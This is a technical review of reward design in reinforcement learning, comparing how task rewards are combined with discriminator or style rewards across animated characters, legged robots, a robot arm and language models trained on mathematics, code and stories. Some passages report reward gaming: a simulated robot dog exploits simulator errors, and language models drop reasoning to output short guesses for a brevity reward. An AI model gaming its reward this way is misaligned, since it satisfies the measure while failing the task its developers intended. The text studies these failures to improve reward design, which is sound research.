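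Jing and colleagues prove that some finite limit always includes the best policy. The result is weak because a large enough limit includes every policy and gives no guidance. A constraint also cannot help an agent that is inside the limit but has never found the task reward. Żołna and colleagues' method, which reduces imitation only after the agent has started to succeed, has the same limitation.

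When demonstrations never succeed, an agent needs another reason to explore beyond them. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and Bossens, 2025) adds two such incentives to imitation learning. One rewards the agent for trying actions whose consequences are uncertain, and the other encourages curiosity about states away from the demonstrated path. On Atari games and simulated robots, the resulting agents outperformed the expert with fewer demonstrations than in earlier work.

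Even with good demonstrations, the agent still has to imitate them well enough to reach the goal. In an experiment with a simulated ant in a maze, *Policy Optimization with Smooth Guidance Learned from State-Only Demonstrations* (2024) found that only its own method reached the goal. The other methods had demonstrations but never found the sparse reward, and one agent kept falling over near the start.

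### Recent work on robots

When rewards are sparse, recent robotics research often uses demonstrations without a discriminator. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with seven others. Some mix demonstrations into the agent's stored experience or start from an imitation policy and improve it. Others learn a reward for progress or measure how closely camera images match an expert's. None of the descriptions mentions a discriminator that trains against the agent.

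One reason may be the added complexity and computation, which *Fill in the Blanks* (2025) criticizes in methods that enrich a sparse reward, including those that train discriminators. It instead reuses a few successful demonstrations as training data and leaves the reward unchanged. Such methods avoid a reward that changes during training, but they also give the agent no continuing incentive to behave like the demonstrator. That may be an advantage for an agent that only needs help finding the task reward.

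### An uninformative reward in poker

An agent can learn very little from a learned reward, even a dense one. *Hybrid-AIRL* (Silue and colleagues) tested adversarial inverse reinforcement learning on two-player limit Texas hold'em, where the task reward arrives only at the end of each hand. The demonstrations consisted of more than a million decisions by human players, including professionals. After training the discriminator, Silue and colleagues used its learned reward to train a new agent, which played against an agent trained on the game's actual payoffs.

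The agent with the learned reward lost 693 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). Professionals consider a margin of 50 thousandths sizeable. Folding every hand would lose about 750, only slightly more than the agent lost.

The data may have contributed to this. Players who fold do not reveal their cards, so the demonstrations contained no folds. But the missing folds cannot fully explain it, because a modified method won 96 thousandths of a big blind per hand with the same data. This method trained the policy partly to predict the experts' actions and added noise to the policy's actions before passing them to the discriminator. Without the noise, the discriminator would have received only near-expert play and had little to learn from.

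Mountain Car, a simpler task, provides an example of an uninformative reward. An underpowered car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. The original method's reward favoured pushing right in most situations and never favoured coasting, so an agent trained on it did not learn to rock. The modified method's reward favoured different actions in different parts of the track, and its agent reached the goal.

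In both tasks, the learned reward replaced the task reward, so the poker result shows the risk of using a discriminator as the only reward. An agent that also received the payoffs might have corrected some of its errors, but the experiments did not test this.

### Step-by-step rewards for reasoning

Language models that solve mathematics problems often learn from a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) adds a discriminator, also a language model. It divides the reasoning into slices of roughly 320 tokens or fewer, and the discriminator judges whether each slice is sound. The discriminator reward is the fraction of slices it judges sound, and it has the same weight as the reward for a correct answer (c = 1).

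The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem. If all of them end in a wrong answer, the task reward is 0 for each, and the model can't learn from comparing them. With the discriminator, an attempt with nine sound slices out of ten earns 0.9 and one with five earns 0.5, so the model can learn from the difference. Because the two rewards have equal weights, a wrong answer can earn at most 1 in total and a correct answer earns at least 1. Good-looking reasoning can therefore never make a wrong answer worth more than a correct one, though it could if c were above 1.

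Before the main training, this discriminator learns from another model's judgements of whether slices are sound. During the main training, it learns to distinguish the model's slices from reference reasoning and to give scores that agree with whether the final answer was correct.

Liu and colleagues tested these parts separately on a model with 7 billion parameters, using problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition:

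| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 54.0% | 38.0% |
| Correct-answer reward only | 56.3% | 40.7% |
| Plus a fixed discriminator | 58.6% | 42.0% |
| Plus a discriminator trained to agree with final answers | 59.4% | 42.8% |
| Plus a discriminator trained to recognise reference reasoning | 60.2% | 43.3% |
| Plus a discriminator trained on both | 61.3% | 44.3% |

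The full method added 5.0 percentage points on the 2024 AIME problems over the correct-answer reward alone, and training took 19 hours instead of 16. Nearly half of the improvement came from a discriminator that stayed fixed during training. Training the discriminator to recognise reference reasoning added 1.6 to 1.9 points, depending on what else it learned. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so that gain is about half a problem per attempt at the full set.

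The original model already solved more than half of the 2024 problems, so it often received the task reward, unlike a robot arm that never stacks a block. But the reward did not show which steps had led to it. The discriminator probably helped more with assigning credit to steps than with finding a first success.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues removed the correct-answer reward and stopped the model after three slices. Trained only on the discriminator's scores, the model reached 57.7% on the 2024 problems after 6 hours. A discriminator that has not first been trained to judge soundness may be less useful on its own. In *Right in the Right Way*, the discriminator reward alone did not make a model better at fixing bugs.

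More frequent feedback can also hurt performance. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* trained three models on school mathematics problems using only a reward learned from demonstrations. With one learned reward per response, the models solved 81–90% of the problems, within about three percentage points of models trained with a reward for correct answers. When the learned reward was given at intervals during the response, accuracy fell for all three models, in one case from 80.6% to 67.6%.

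## Dense task rewards: the discriminator as a standard of style

When the task reward is dense, an agent can learn the task without demonstrations. Many movements then earn almost the same task reward, and the discriminator reward determines which of them the agent uses.

For example, Peng and colleagues train an animated character to move at a target speed in a target direction. At each step its task reward is

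exp(−0.25 × (target speed − speed in the target direction)²),

with speeds in metres per second. At the right speed the reward is 1 whether the character strides, shuffles or hops, so any gait with a higher style reward also has a higher total. The peak is flat, too. Missing the target by 0.2 metres per second lowers the task reward by only 1%, so the character can trade a little accuracy for a more natural gait at almost no cost.

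### Adversarial Motion Priors

Peng and colleagues' method, Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), trains the policy and the discriminator in turn, as GAIL does, but adds a goal. Each episode starts with the character in a pose from a random moment in the recordings. The policy receives the goal, such as a direction and a speed, and the state of the character's body. It chooses target joint angles 30 times per second. The task reward scores each step against the goal, and the discriminator scores the change from one state to the next for style. The two rewards have equal weight (λ = 0.5).

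Because the discriminator gets no information about the task, the recordings need no labels and can serve several tasks. Peng and colleagues used one set of 56 walking, jogging and running clips for following a heading, reaching a location and dribbling a football. They also used a single 18-second zombie-walk clip for the same three tasks. However, they trained a new discriminator for every policy, so only the recordings were reused. They also note that a discriminator may depend on the task indirectly, since it is trained on the movements of a character doing that task.

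The table shows the humanoid character's average task return, on a scale from the lowest possible (0) to the highest possible (1):

| Task | Recorded motion | Task return |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a heading at 1–5 m/s | Walking, jogging and running | 0.90 |
| Follow a heading at 1–5 m/s | Running only | 0.63 |
| Follow a heading at 1–5 m/s | Walking only | 0.46 |
| Follow a heading at 1 m/s | Zombie walk | 0.94 |
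| Reach a location | Walking, jogging and running | 0.63 |
| Reach a location | Zombie walk | 0.50 |
| Dribble a ball to a location | Walking, jogging and running | 0.78 |
| Dribble a ball to a location | Zombie walk | 0.60 |
| Approach a target and hit it | Walking and punching | 0.73 |
| Cross stepping stones | Jumping | 0.56 |
| Cross stepping stones | Cartwheels | 0.43 |
| Cross an obstacle course | Running, leaping and rolling | 0.27 |

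These returns are not success rates. When the task is to reach a location, even a perfect character loses reward on the way, because 70% of the reward depends on being close to the location and that part is almost zero at a distance of three metres.

The task reward also selects among the recorded movements. With the mixed set of clips, the character walked at about 1 metre per second, jogged at 2.5 and ran at 4.5, although its rewards did not specify gaits. In the hitting task, it walked up to the target and then punched it, which no single clip showed. After Peng and colleagues added clips of people getting up from the ground, a character that fell forward would tuck into a roll to get up faster, even though the recordings did not include a roll.

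To test whether the style reward hurt task performance, the AMP paper also trained characters on the same tasks without recorded motion. It describes task performance as comparable and the movements with AMP as substantially more lifelike. The evidence is a set of learning curves and a video, so the gain in naturalness is not quantified. The paper also tested a controller that first learned to imitate the clips and then learned each task from the task reward alone. This controller learned the tasks faster, but only after 300 million samples of imitation, while AMP needed 100–300 million samples in total.

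Given a large and varied set of recordings, a policy trained with AMP may imitate only a few clips and ignore others that would suit the task better, a problem known as mode collapse. Training can also settle on a poor imitation. When Peng and colleagues used only the style reward and a single clip of a front flip, the character shuffled forwards to avoid falling. An older method, which compares the character with one clip pose by pose, matched the recording more closely than AMP did on 18 of 20 movements. But that method requires specifying which clip to follow at each moment, which is hard when a task calls for several.

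### A robot dog

*Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022) tested the method on a real four-legged robot. The robot had to follow commands for forward, sideways and turning speed, and its task reward had one term for linear speed and one for turning. With these two terms alone, a simulated robot learned to move by vibrating its legs against the ground. This motion exploited inaccuracies in the simulator and was too violent to try on the real robot.

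Designers usually prevent such behaviour by adding terms to the reward. The hand-written reward in this comparison had 13 terms, including penalties for torque, abrupt changes of action and collisions. Escontrela and colleagues replaced all 13 with a discriminator trained on 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German shepherd, and set λ to 0.65. They measured speed and energy use in simulation, with energy use expressed as the cost of transport. This is mechanical power divided by the product of weight and speed, so a lower value means that less energy is needed to carry the same weight the same distance.

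| Commanded speed (m/s) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed with discriminator | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| Speed with 13 hand-written terms | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| Speed with task reward only | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Cost of transport with discriminator | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Cost of transport with 13 hand-written terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
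| Cost of transport with task reward only | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |

The version trained with the discriminator had a cost of transport 21–32% lower than the version trained with hand-written style terms. Both tracked the commanded speed less accurately than the version trained with only the task reward, missing it by about 0.06 metres per second on average, compared with less than 0.02.

When the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second, the real robot also changed gait from a pace, in which the legs on each side move together, to a canter, which has a phase with no feet on the ground. It could follow a route with sharp turns and track speeds that were not in the recordings.

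Escontrela and colleagues attribute the energy savings to dogs' evolved ways of moving and to the changes of gait. This is plausible, but they compared the discriminator with only one hand-written reward, and a larger penalty on torque might have narrowed the gap. *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards* (2025) argues that a style reward mainly captures the visible pattern of the joints and largely misses passive dynamics, the motion a body gets from its own weight and springiness without effort. It therefore adds a third, hand-designed reward to the task and style rewards.

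### Commands outside the demonstrations

The task and style rewards conflict when no recorded movement can carry out the command. In Peng and colleagues' heading task, characters trained only on walking clips kept walking even when the target speed required running. A character that followed slow commands perfectly but never exceeded 1.1 metres per second would have a return of about 0.47. The measured return was 0.46, so these characters did little to meet the faster commands.

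A rough calculation shows how the weight affects this choice. Suppose a natural walk earns a style reward of 0.75 per step, as for a perfect imitator, and an unnatural run earns 0. A character that walks e metres per second too slowly loses 1 − exp(−0.25e²) in task reward. Running at the commanded speed gives a higher total when this loss is greater than 0.75c:

| Relative weight c | Running pays if walking is too slow by more than |
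|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 m/s |
| 0.5 | 1.4 m/s |
| 1 | 2.4 m/s |
| 1.33 or more | Never |

Peng and colleagues used c = 1, so a character that walks at 1.1 metres per second should earn more reward by running unnaturally when the commanded speed is above about 3.5 metres per second. Their characters did not do this, possibly because training proceeds in small steps. At a commanded speed of 5 metres per second, speeding up from 1.1 to 2.1 raises the task reward only from 0.02 to 0.12. If the faster gait loses more than 0.1 in style reward, the character has no incentive to start speeding up.

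In another experiment, the character had to walk in a given direction while holding its right hand at a given height. The weights were the same for all three sets of clips:

| Recorded motion | Return for heading | Return for hand height |
|---|---|---|
| Walking only | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Waving only | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Walking and waving, in separate clips | 0.89 | 0.89 |

(The walking-only character did far better on heading here than in the earlier test, which suggests that the commanded speeds were within walking range.)

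With only walking clips, the character tended not to raise its hand when commanded. With only waving clips, it walked as commanded, but with a clumsy shuffle. The shape of the task rewards may explain why the same weights led to these different failures. When the hand is half a metre from its target height, the character gets only 2% of the maximum reward for hand height, so raising the hand slightly adds almost nothing. When the character is 1 metre per second too slow, it still gets 78% of the maximum reward for heading, and that reward grows noticeably with each small increase in speed. Using both sets of clips mostly resolved the conflict, although the character sometimes moved unnaturally when it had to hold its hand high.

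Robots show the same trade-off. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) trained a costumed humanoid robot with style coefficients of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. As the coefficient rose, the safety score fell from 0.720 to 0.696 to 0.679, while the movement became more human-like. *HuMBLE* found a similar pattern without using a discriminator. It divided its simulated training environments between imitating human motion and following commands. A policy trained only on commands quickly lost its human style, and one trained only on imitation fell over when told to sidestep.

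Designers resolve the conflict in different ways. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) gives the style reward a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.65 for Escontrela and colleagues' robot dog. *FMP* describes a scheme that multiplies the two rewards, so that progress on the task is rewarded only when the motion is natural.

### Standards that depend on the situation

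Even when the recordings contain the right movement, an ordinary AMP discriminator scores only whether a movement resembles the recordings, not whether it suits the situation. It scores a run equally well whether the target is one metre away or twenty. Two systems from 2026 make the discriminator's standard depend on the situation.

Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors*, trained one policy for a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, using three recorded clips. During training, a fixed rule based on the tilt of the body selects one of two discriminators. If the robot is far from upright, the discriminator compares its movement with a clip of a person falling and getting up. Otherwise, another discriminator compares it with walking and running. This second discriminator also receives the commanded speed,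 and the faster the command, the more of its reference examples come from the running clip. (Lu and colleagues give the switching angle as about 37°, but their formula works out at about 66°.)

The real robot got up from its front and its back, then walked and ran, all with the same controller. It followed forward speed commands of up to 3 metres per second, though an operator had to enable speeds above 1 metre per second. Lu and colleagues report no success rates and no comparison with a single discriminator, so their results show that the design can work but not how much the second discriminator contributes. The task reward also has to make standing up worthwhile, because both style rewards use −log(1 − D), which gives the robot a positive reward even while it is on the ground.

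*Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (Mo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's experience to determine which recordings suit each situation. A separate network learns to match situations, such as the position of a target, with movements that led to better outcomes than expected. The resulting scores give each recording a weight between 0.5 and 2, and the weighted recordings are used to train a small correction to the discriminator's output. By the end of training, the method favoured walking clips when the target was nearby and in front of the character, and fast running when it was distant.

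The two rewards had equal weights in all five simulated tasks. The new method had the higher task return in each:

| Task | Ordinary AMP | With situation-dependent correction |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a location | 408 | 467 |
| Follow a commanded speed while facing a given way | 299 | 480 |
| Follow a path | 184 | 302 |
| Dodge a thrown ball | 424 | 458 |
| Dribble a ball | 319 | 456 |

The new method also depended less than ordinary AMP on how often each movement appeared in the recordings. When Mo and colleagues included 100 copies of every walking clip, ordinary AMP's return for reaching a location fell from 408 to 361, while the new method's fell from 467 to 454.

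The learned matching accounts for only part of the improvement. When Mo and colleagues gave the correction access to the situation but weighted all recordings equally, the return for dribbling was already 441. The return for dodging was 430, so the matching provided most of the gain on that task. They did not measure motion quality, so style could have worsened as returns rose. The method also cannot supply movements missing from the recordings, so it would not teach a character with only walking clips to run naturally.

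### A human-like hammer swing

Style can also improve task performance. A person swings a hammer back before striking, which stores energy for the blow. A robot that learns only from a task reward tends to move the hammer straight to the nail. Ma, Tian and Gao (2025), in *Manipulate as Human*, trained a seven-jointed robot arm on five videos of people hammering, each less than a second long. The task reward had one term for the force on the nail and another for the distance between hammer and nail.

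Ma and colleagues compared the result with a planned path and with the same learning method without the discriminator, using ten simulated trials each:

| Method | Impulse on the nail | Impulse per unit of energy | Distance from human path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and style rewards | 4,238 | 1.56 | 0.29 |
| Task reward only | 2,507 | 1.26 | 1.36 |
| Planned path | 2,351 | 1.34 | 0.88 |

The style reward raised the impulse by 69%. Only this comparison is useful, because the absolute values are implausible. One of them, 4,238 kilogram-metres per second, is the momentum of a one-tonne car at about 15 kilometres per hour. The real arm also hammered a nail with a human-like swing, but Ma and colleagues give no measurements from it.

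The task reward has a weight of 0.6 and the style reward 0.4, but the force term in the task reward is also multiplied by 100,000. Taken at face value, these numbers mean that one blow at the desired force adds 60,000 to the total, while the style reward can add at most about 61 over an episode of 152 steps. The style reward is therefore far too small to outweigh the reward for hitting the nail. It can still favour one swing over another when both earn the same force reward, as they do when both reach the desired force, because the force term stops growing at that point.

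### How much hand-written reward remains

Escontrela and colleagues' title presents motion priors as substitutes for complex reward functions. One test is to count the hand-written terms that designers still use alongside the discriminator:

| System | Robot or character | Hand-written terms |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Animated characters | 1 for following a heading, 2 for reaching a location, 4 for dribbling |
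| Escontrela and colleagues | Real four-legged robot | 2 |
| Ma and colleagues | Real robot arm | 2 |
| Mo and colleagues | Simulated humanoids | 2–4, depending on the task |
| Lu and colleagues | Real humanoid | 5 groups of terms |

The claim holds for the first four, though some of their terms still concern the manner of movement. Mo and colleagues, for example, reward avoiding unnecessary steps while dodging. Besides terms for following commands, Lu and colleagues keep separate groups of terms for smoothness, posture, energy use and falls.

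*Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a G1 humanoid to walk and to get up after falling, with a separate discriminator for each. It also uses 21 hand-written reward terms for walking and 24 for getting up. Only two of the walking terms reward the robot for following the commanded speed and turning rate. Most of the others penalise things like high torque, slipping feet, collisions and jerky actions.

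Some of these terms cover torque, contact with the ground and the tilt of the body, which the discriminator cannot measure directly because its only inputs are the positions of 20 joints over five time steps. Other terms overlap with the discriminator. The walking reward penalises arm and hip joints for deviating from a default pose, even though the positions of those joints are among the discriminator's inputs. The paper also classes seven of the terms for getting up as style rewards.

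The discriminator may still have improved the movement. In simulation, the final policy got up in 96.9% of trials on ground scattered with blocks, compared with 84.3% for an earlier controller without a discriminator. Its joints also accelerated more smoothly. The two controllers were trained differently in other ways, so the discriminator may not be responsible for all of the difference. Zhao and colleagues did not test which of the hand-written terms they could remove.

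Adding more behaviours can also require more tuning. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one reward formulation for five gaits, but sets many of the weights separately for each. Forward speed has a weight of 5 for walking, 8 for goose-stepping, 20 for running and 0 for jumping. Jumping also has extra terms for height and take-off speed, with weights of 150 and 120.

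## Multiplying the two rewards instead of adding them

Most systems that combine a task reward with a discriminator reward add them, and recent work on humanoid walking, such as *DAMP* (2026), still does. Adding lets more of one reward make up for less of the other, whereas multiplying gives an agent nothing if its task reward is zero, however closely its behavior resembles the demonstrations.

### Four outcomes

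Suppose the task reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The discriminator reward is D itself, which is 0.9 for an attempt that looks like the reference behaviour and 0.1 for one that does not. With equal weights (c = 1), the totals are:

| Outcome | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Success, like the reference | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Success, unlike the reference | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Failure, like the reference | 0.9 | 0 |
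| Failure, unlike the reference | 0.1 | 0 |

Adding the two rewards gives 0.9 to an attempt that fails the task in the right style, almost as much as to one that succeeds in the wrong style. Multiplying them gives a large reward only when the attempt succeeds in the right style.

Whether the rewards are multiplied or added affects what an agent does when success is uncertain. Suppose the task reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Copying the demonstrator's manner earns a discriminator reward of 0.9 but always fails, while an awkward method earns 0.1 and succeeds half the time. Under the sum, copying earns 0.9 and the awkward method averages 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the agent learns to copy and never completes the task. Under the product, copying earns 0 and the awkward method averages 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the agent learns the awkward method.

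*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a slope calculation. If r is the task reward and s is the style score, a small improvement in style raises the sum r + cs at the rate c, however well the agent does the task, but raises the product rs at the rate r. Style therefore matters more as the agent gets better at the task. Likewise, task success raises the product at the rate s, so it adds little while the discriminator can easily recognise the agent's behaviour.

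A product has no relative weight to choose. Rescaling the task reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas in a sum it amounts to changing the weight c. But the designer still sets the balance between task and style by choosing the formula. If D is 9 times as high for the right style as for the wrong one, a success in the right style earns 9 times as much when the style score is D, and 81 times as much when it is D².

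The style score also has to be non-negative. If it were log D, a correct answer with D = 0.2 would get a reward of −1.6 and a wrong answer would get 0, so the agent would learn to prefer wrong answers. The log-odds reward has the same problem whenever D is below one half.

### No success, no signal

If the agent never succeeds, the product is zero on every attempt and the agent has nothing to learn from. A sum would still reward the agent for imitation, which can lead to its first success.

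Even occasional success may not be enough for algorithms that learn by comparing several attempts at the same problem, such as GRPO, which is common for language models. With groups of eight attempts and a success rate of 1%, about 92% of groups contain no correct attempt (0.99⁸ is 0.92). Multiplying the rewards gives every attempt in those groups a zero, so the algorithm can't learn from them, whereas Liu and colleagues' sum could still rank the attempts by the soundness of their steps.

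Robots usually receive a reward at every step, so the product is calculated at each step, and the style reward counts only on steps with some task reward. If a tennis robot earned task reward only in the tenth of a second around hitting the ball, the product would give no direct reward for a natural backswing or follow-through.

### A product with a floor

In *FMP*, published in November 2026, Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues limit how much a bad style score can take away. They train a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to walk to a goal or follow steering commands, using

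total reward = task reward × (β + (1 − β) × style score).

The task reward, the style score and the fixed floor β all lie between 0 and 1. The formula here omits a third factor, which favours smooth actions. When β = 0, the combined reward is the product of the task reward and the style score. As β approaches 1, the effect of the style score on the combined reward shrinks to zero.

The style score here comes from a flow-matching model rather than a discriminator. A flow-matching model is a generative model that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples. Cheng and colleagues train theirs on 0.2-second windows of recorded human motion, then freeze it before training the robot. During the robot's training, they blend its last 0.2 seconds of motion with noise, and the model turns the blend back into a realistic movement. The closer the robot's own motion is to this corrected version,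 the higher its style score.

For walking to a goal, the task reward is exp(−0.25 × distance in metres), which is 0.37 at 4 metres and 0.61 at 2 metres. Early in training the robot's motion is poor, so suppose its style score is 0.05:

| | Reward at 4 m | Reward at 2 m | Gain from approaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain product, style 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.012 |
| Floor of 0.3, style 0.05 | 0.123 | 0.203 | 0.080 |
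| Floor of 0.3, style 0.8 | 0.316 | 0.522 | 0.205 |

The floor makes the gain from approaching the goal almost seven times larger while the robot still moves badly, and the robot can still gain plenty of reward by moving well.

Multiplying out the formula gives

β × task reward + (1 − β) × task reward × style score.

The robot gets a share β of the task reward unconditionally, and the rest in proportion to its style. Going from the worst style to the best multiplies the total by at most 1/β, which is 3.3 for β = 0.3 and 10 for β = 0.1. If moving unnaturally would increase the task reward by more than this factor, the robot would do so. With this floor, the designer again has to choose a number, β, which has much the same effect as the relative weight in a sum.

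The floor does not help an agent whose task reward is zero, because it is applied before the multiplication and the product is still zero. This problem does not arise when the task is walking to a goal, since the task reward is 0.08 even at 10 metres, the longest starting distance. For carrying boxes and playing tennis, Cheng and colleagues train a separate value function for each reward instead of multiplying the rewards.

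They also put a discriminator's score through the same formula, with β = 0.1, which tests whether the product works with an adversarial reward. The table gives the distance between the robot's poses and held-out recordings. A value of 1 is the distance between two separate parts of the recordings themselves:

| Source of the style score | Walking to a goal | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 233 | 193 |
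| Discriminator trained with the policy | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Discriminator frozen after training on the other task | 316 | 253 |
| Flow-matching model, frozen | 5.4 | 4.0 |

All the policies did about equally well at the tasks. Training the discriminator alongside the policy gave the most natural motion, so the floored product works at least as well with an adversarial reward as with a fixed one. Freezing the discriminator and reusing it made the motion worse than having no style score. The experiments do not include a sum or other values of β on the same task, so they do not show how much the product itself contributed.

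### Sums, products and short answers

For a direct comparison of the formulas, the best evidence comes from language models with a hand-written second reward. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another reward of 1 for using fewer than 200 tokens. They tried a sum, a rule that takes the smaller of the two rewards (which is the same as a product when both are 0 or 1), and

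correctness × (1 + brevity)/2.

The last formula is a product with a floor of 0.5. A long correct answer earns 0.5, a short correct answer 1 and a wrong answer nothing. These are the results for a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Training reward | At least one of four attempts correct | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
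| Sum | 22.0% | 9 |
| Product | 21.9% | 9 |
| Product with a floor of 0.5 | 58.1% | 175 |

When the two rewards were added, the model stopped reasoning and produced only a guess, which earns the brevity reward every time and is sometimes right. Weighting correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1 made no real difference (21.3%). GRPO usually divides the rewards in a group by their spread. When every attempt at a hard problem is wrong, the rewards differ only because of length, and the division scales that difference up to full size however small its weight. Rewarding failed attempts for a second quality helped in Liu and colleagues' system, where that quality was sound reasoning, but here it was brevity, and the model learned to guess.

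The plain product did just as badly, even though it gives no reward for a short wrong answer. Li, Woo and colleagues' theory does not cover this case, but a possible reason is that only 0.3% of the starting model's responses were both correct and short. A long correct solution got a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer, so training did not encourage the model to solve problems at length first and shorten its solutions later. The easiest way to get any reward was a lucky guess. The floor fixes this by rewarding long correct solutions too.

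A plain product can therefore fail because attempts lack the right style, as well as because they don't succeed at the task. A discriminator's output is rarely exactly zero, so this failure is less abrupt than with a yes-or-no rule, but a discriminator that gives every correct attempt a D of 0.01 still brings the product close to zero.

On programming problems with a reward for fast programs, training on the sum of the two rewards again led the model to write fast programs that were wrong. It solved 35.0% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 59.5% when trained on the floored product and 59.3% when trained on correctness alone. Training on the floored product also made the programs about 11% faster than training on correctness alone.

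Other recent methods for language models use similar formulas. Li, Lou and colleagues multiply the task reward by a factor that falls as a response gets longer. At their chosen setting, the factor is 0.75 for a response of average length and 0.60 for one twice as long, so it stays well above zero for ordinary responses. When they added a length term instead, performance fell sharply at every weight they tried. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) scores reasoning by multiplying several penalty factors, and keeps each factor above zero so that one kind of flaw cannot reduce the whole score to zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account, describes a search agent with extra rewards for behavior such as citing evidence and keeping costs down. To fix the linear sum, the practitioners multiplied these extra rewards by a gate that is closed when the answer is wrong, and left the correctness reward outside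 the gate.

None of these second rewards changes during training, whereas a discriminator's does.

### A verifier times a discriminator

*Right in the Right Way*, by Damani, Puri and colleagues, appeared in July 2026 and applies a plain product to language models with a discriminator. The method is called VARL, short for verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning. Its reward is

1 if the output passes the verifier, otherwise 0, × D.

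The discriminator starts as a copy of the language model with a classification layer on top. It receives the prompt and selected features of the output. Damani and colleagues train it only on outputs that pass the verifier, because its score doesn't change the reward for outputs that fail.

The method uses the discriminator's output, D, as the style score because it is always positive and never exceeds 1. Since D is positive, a correct answer never earns less than a wrong one, and the upper limit prevents a single unusual output from dominating an update.

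The reward pushes the model towards the human mixture of outputs, not just towards the most common human choice. Suppose 90% of human bug fixes are small edits and 10% are rewrites. If all of the model's correct fixes were small edits, the best discriminator would give them a D of 0.9/(0.9 + 1) = 0.47 and an occasional correct rewrite a D of nearly 1. A fixed bonus for small edits would not push the model towards the human mixture.

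### Pass rate times similarity

Damani and colleagues split the expected reward on a given prompt into two factors, the pass rate and a measure of similarity to the demonstrations. Their formula averages D over all of the model's outputs, correct or not. That is right only if correctness and D are uncorrelated. In general,

expected reward = pass rate × average D over the correct outputs.

Suppose half of a model's fixes are small edits with a D of 0.8, of which 30% pass, and half are rewrites with a D of 0.2, of which 70% pass. The expected reward is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.19. Multiplying the pass rate of 0.5 by the average D over all outputs, also 0.5, gives 0.25. The expected reward differs from this by −0.06, which is the covariance between passing and D. Li, Lou and colleagues include this covariance when they calculate the average of a product. Multiplying the pass rate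 by the average D over the correct outputs alone, 0.38, gives the correct value of 0.19.

The correction fits the way VARL trains its discriminator. Since the discriminator sees only correct outputs from the model, the distribution it compares with the demonstrations is that of the correct outputs. For the best discriminator, the average D over them is

1/2 − (Vincze–Le Cam divergence)/4.

This divergence also measures how much two distributions differ. It ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 2, when they do not overlap, so the average D falls from 1/2 to 0 as the divergence increases.

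Because the rewards are multiplied, the objective depends on the relative change in each factor. If the pass rate rises from 50% to 60%, a gain of one fifth, the objective improves as long as the average D keeps more than five sixths of its value. When the pass rate is low, a few more percentage points of accuracy can therefore outweigh a large loss of style. A model that already passes 90% of the time can gain little from accuracy and much more from style.

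### Bug fixes and stories

For bug fixing, Damani and colleagues used 22,000 faulty Python programs from programming competitions, each with a human fix and a set of unit tests, and held back 500 more for evaluation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model. The discriminator saw the problem, the faulty program and the proposed fix, but not the model's reasoning.

VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as training on the unit tests alone, and its edits were about as small as the human ones. The model trained on the tests alone tended to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions in the prompt not to. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the human fixes token by token, produced small edits, but they were not reliably correct.

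One of the programs had two faults. It assigned the result of Python's sort method to a variable, which sets the variable to None, and it used the wrong symbol for powers. The fine-tuned model corrected only the symbol. The model trained on tests replaced the program with a new one, which was also wrong. VARL's model corrected both faults and changed nothing else.

A hand-written penalty on the number of changed tokens might have worked as well here, since edit size is easy to measure, but fiction has no such obvious measure. In the second experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote stories in response to Reddit prompts, with 25,000 prompts and human stories for training. The task reward came from another language model, which compared each story with a human one and chose the better. Which story is better is more a matter of taste than a verifiable fact, so Damani and colleagues used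 a different, stronger judge for the final evaluation.

VARL raised the share of comparisons won against human stories from 2% to 22%, where 50% would mean parity. Training on the judge's verdict alone scored slightly higher but narrowed the range of stories. More than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human ones across 15 features such as genre, pacing and type of ending.

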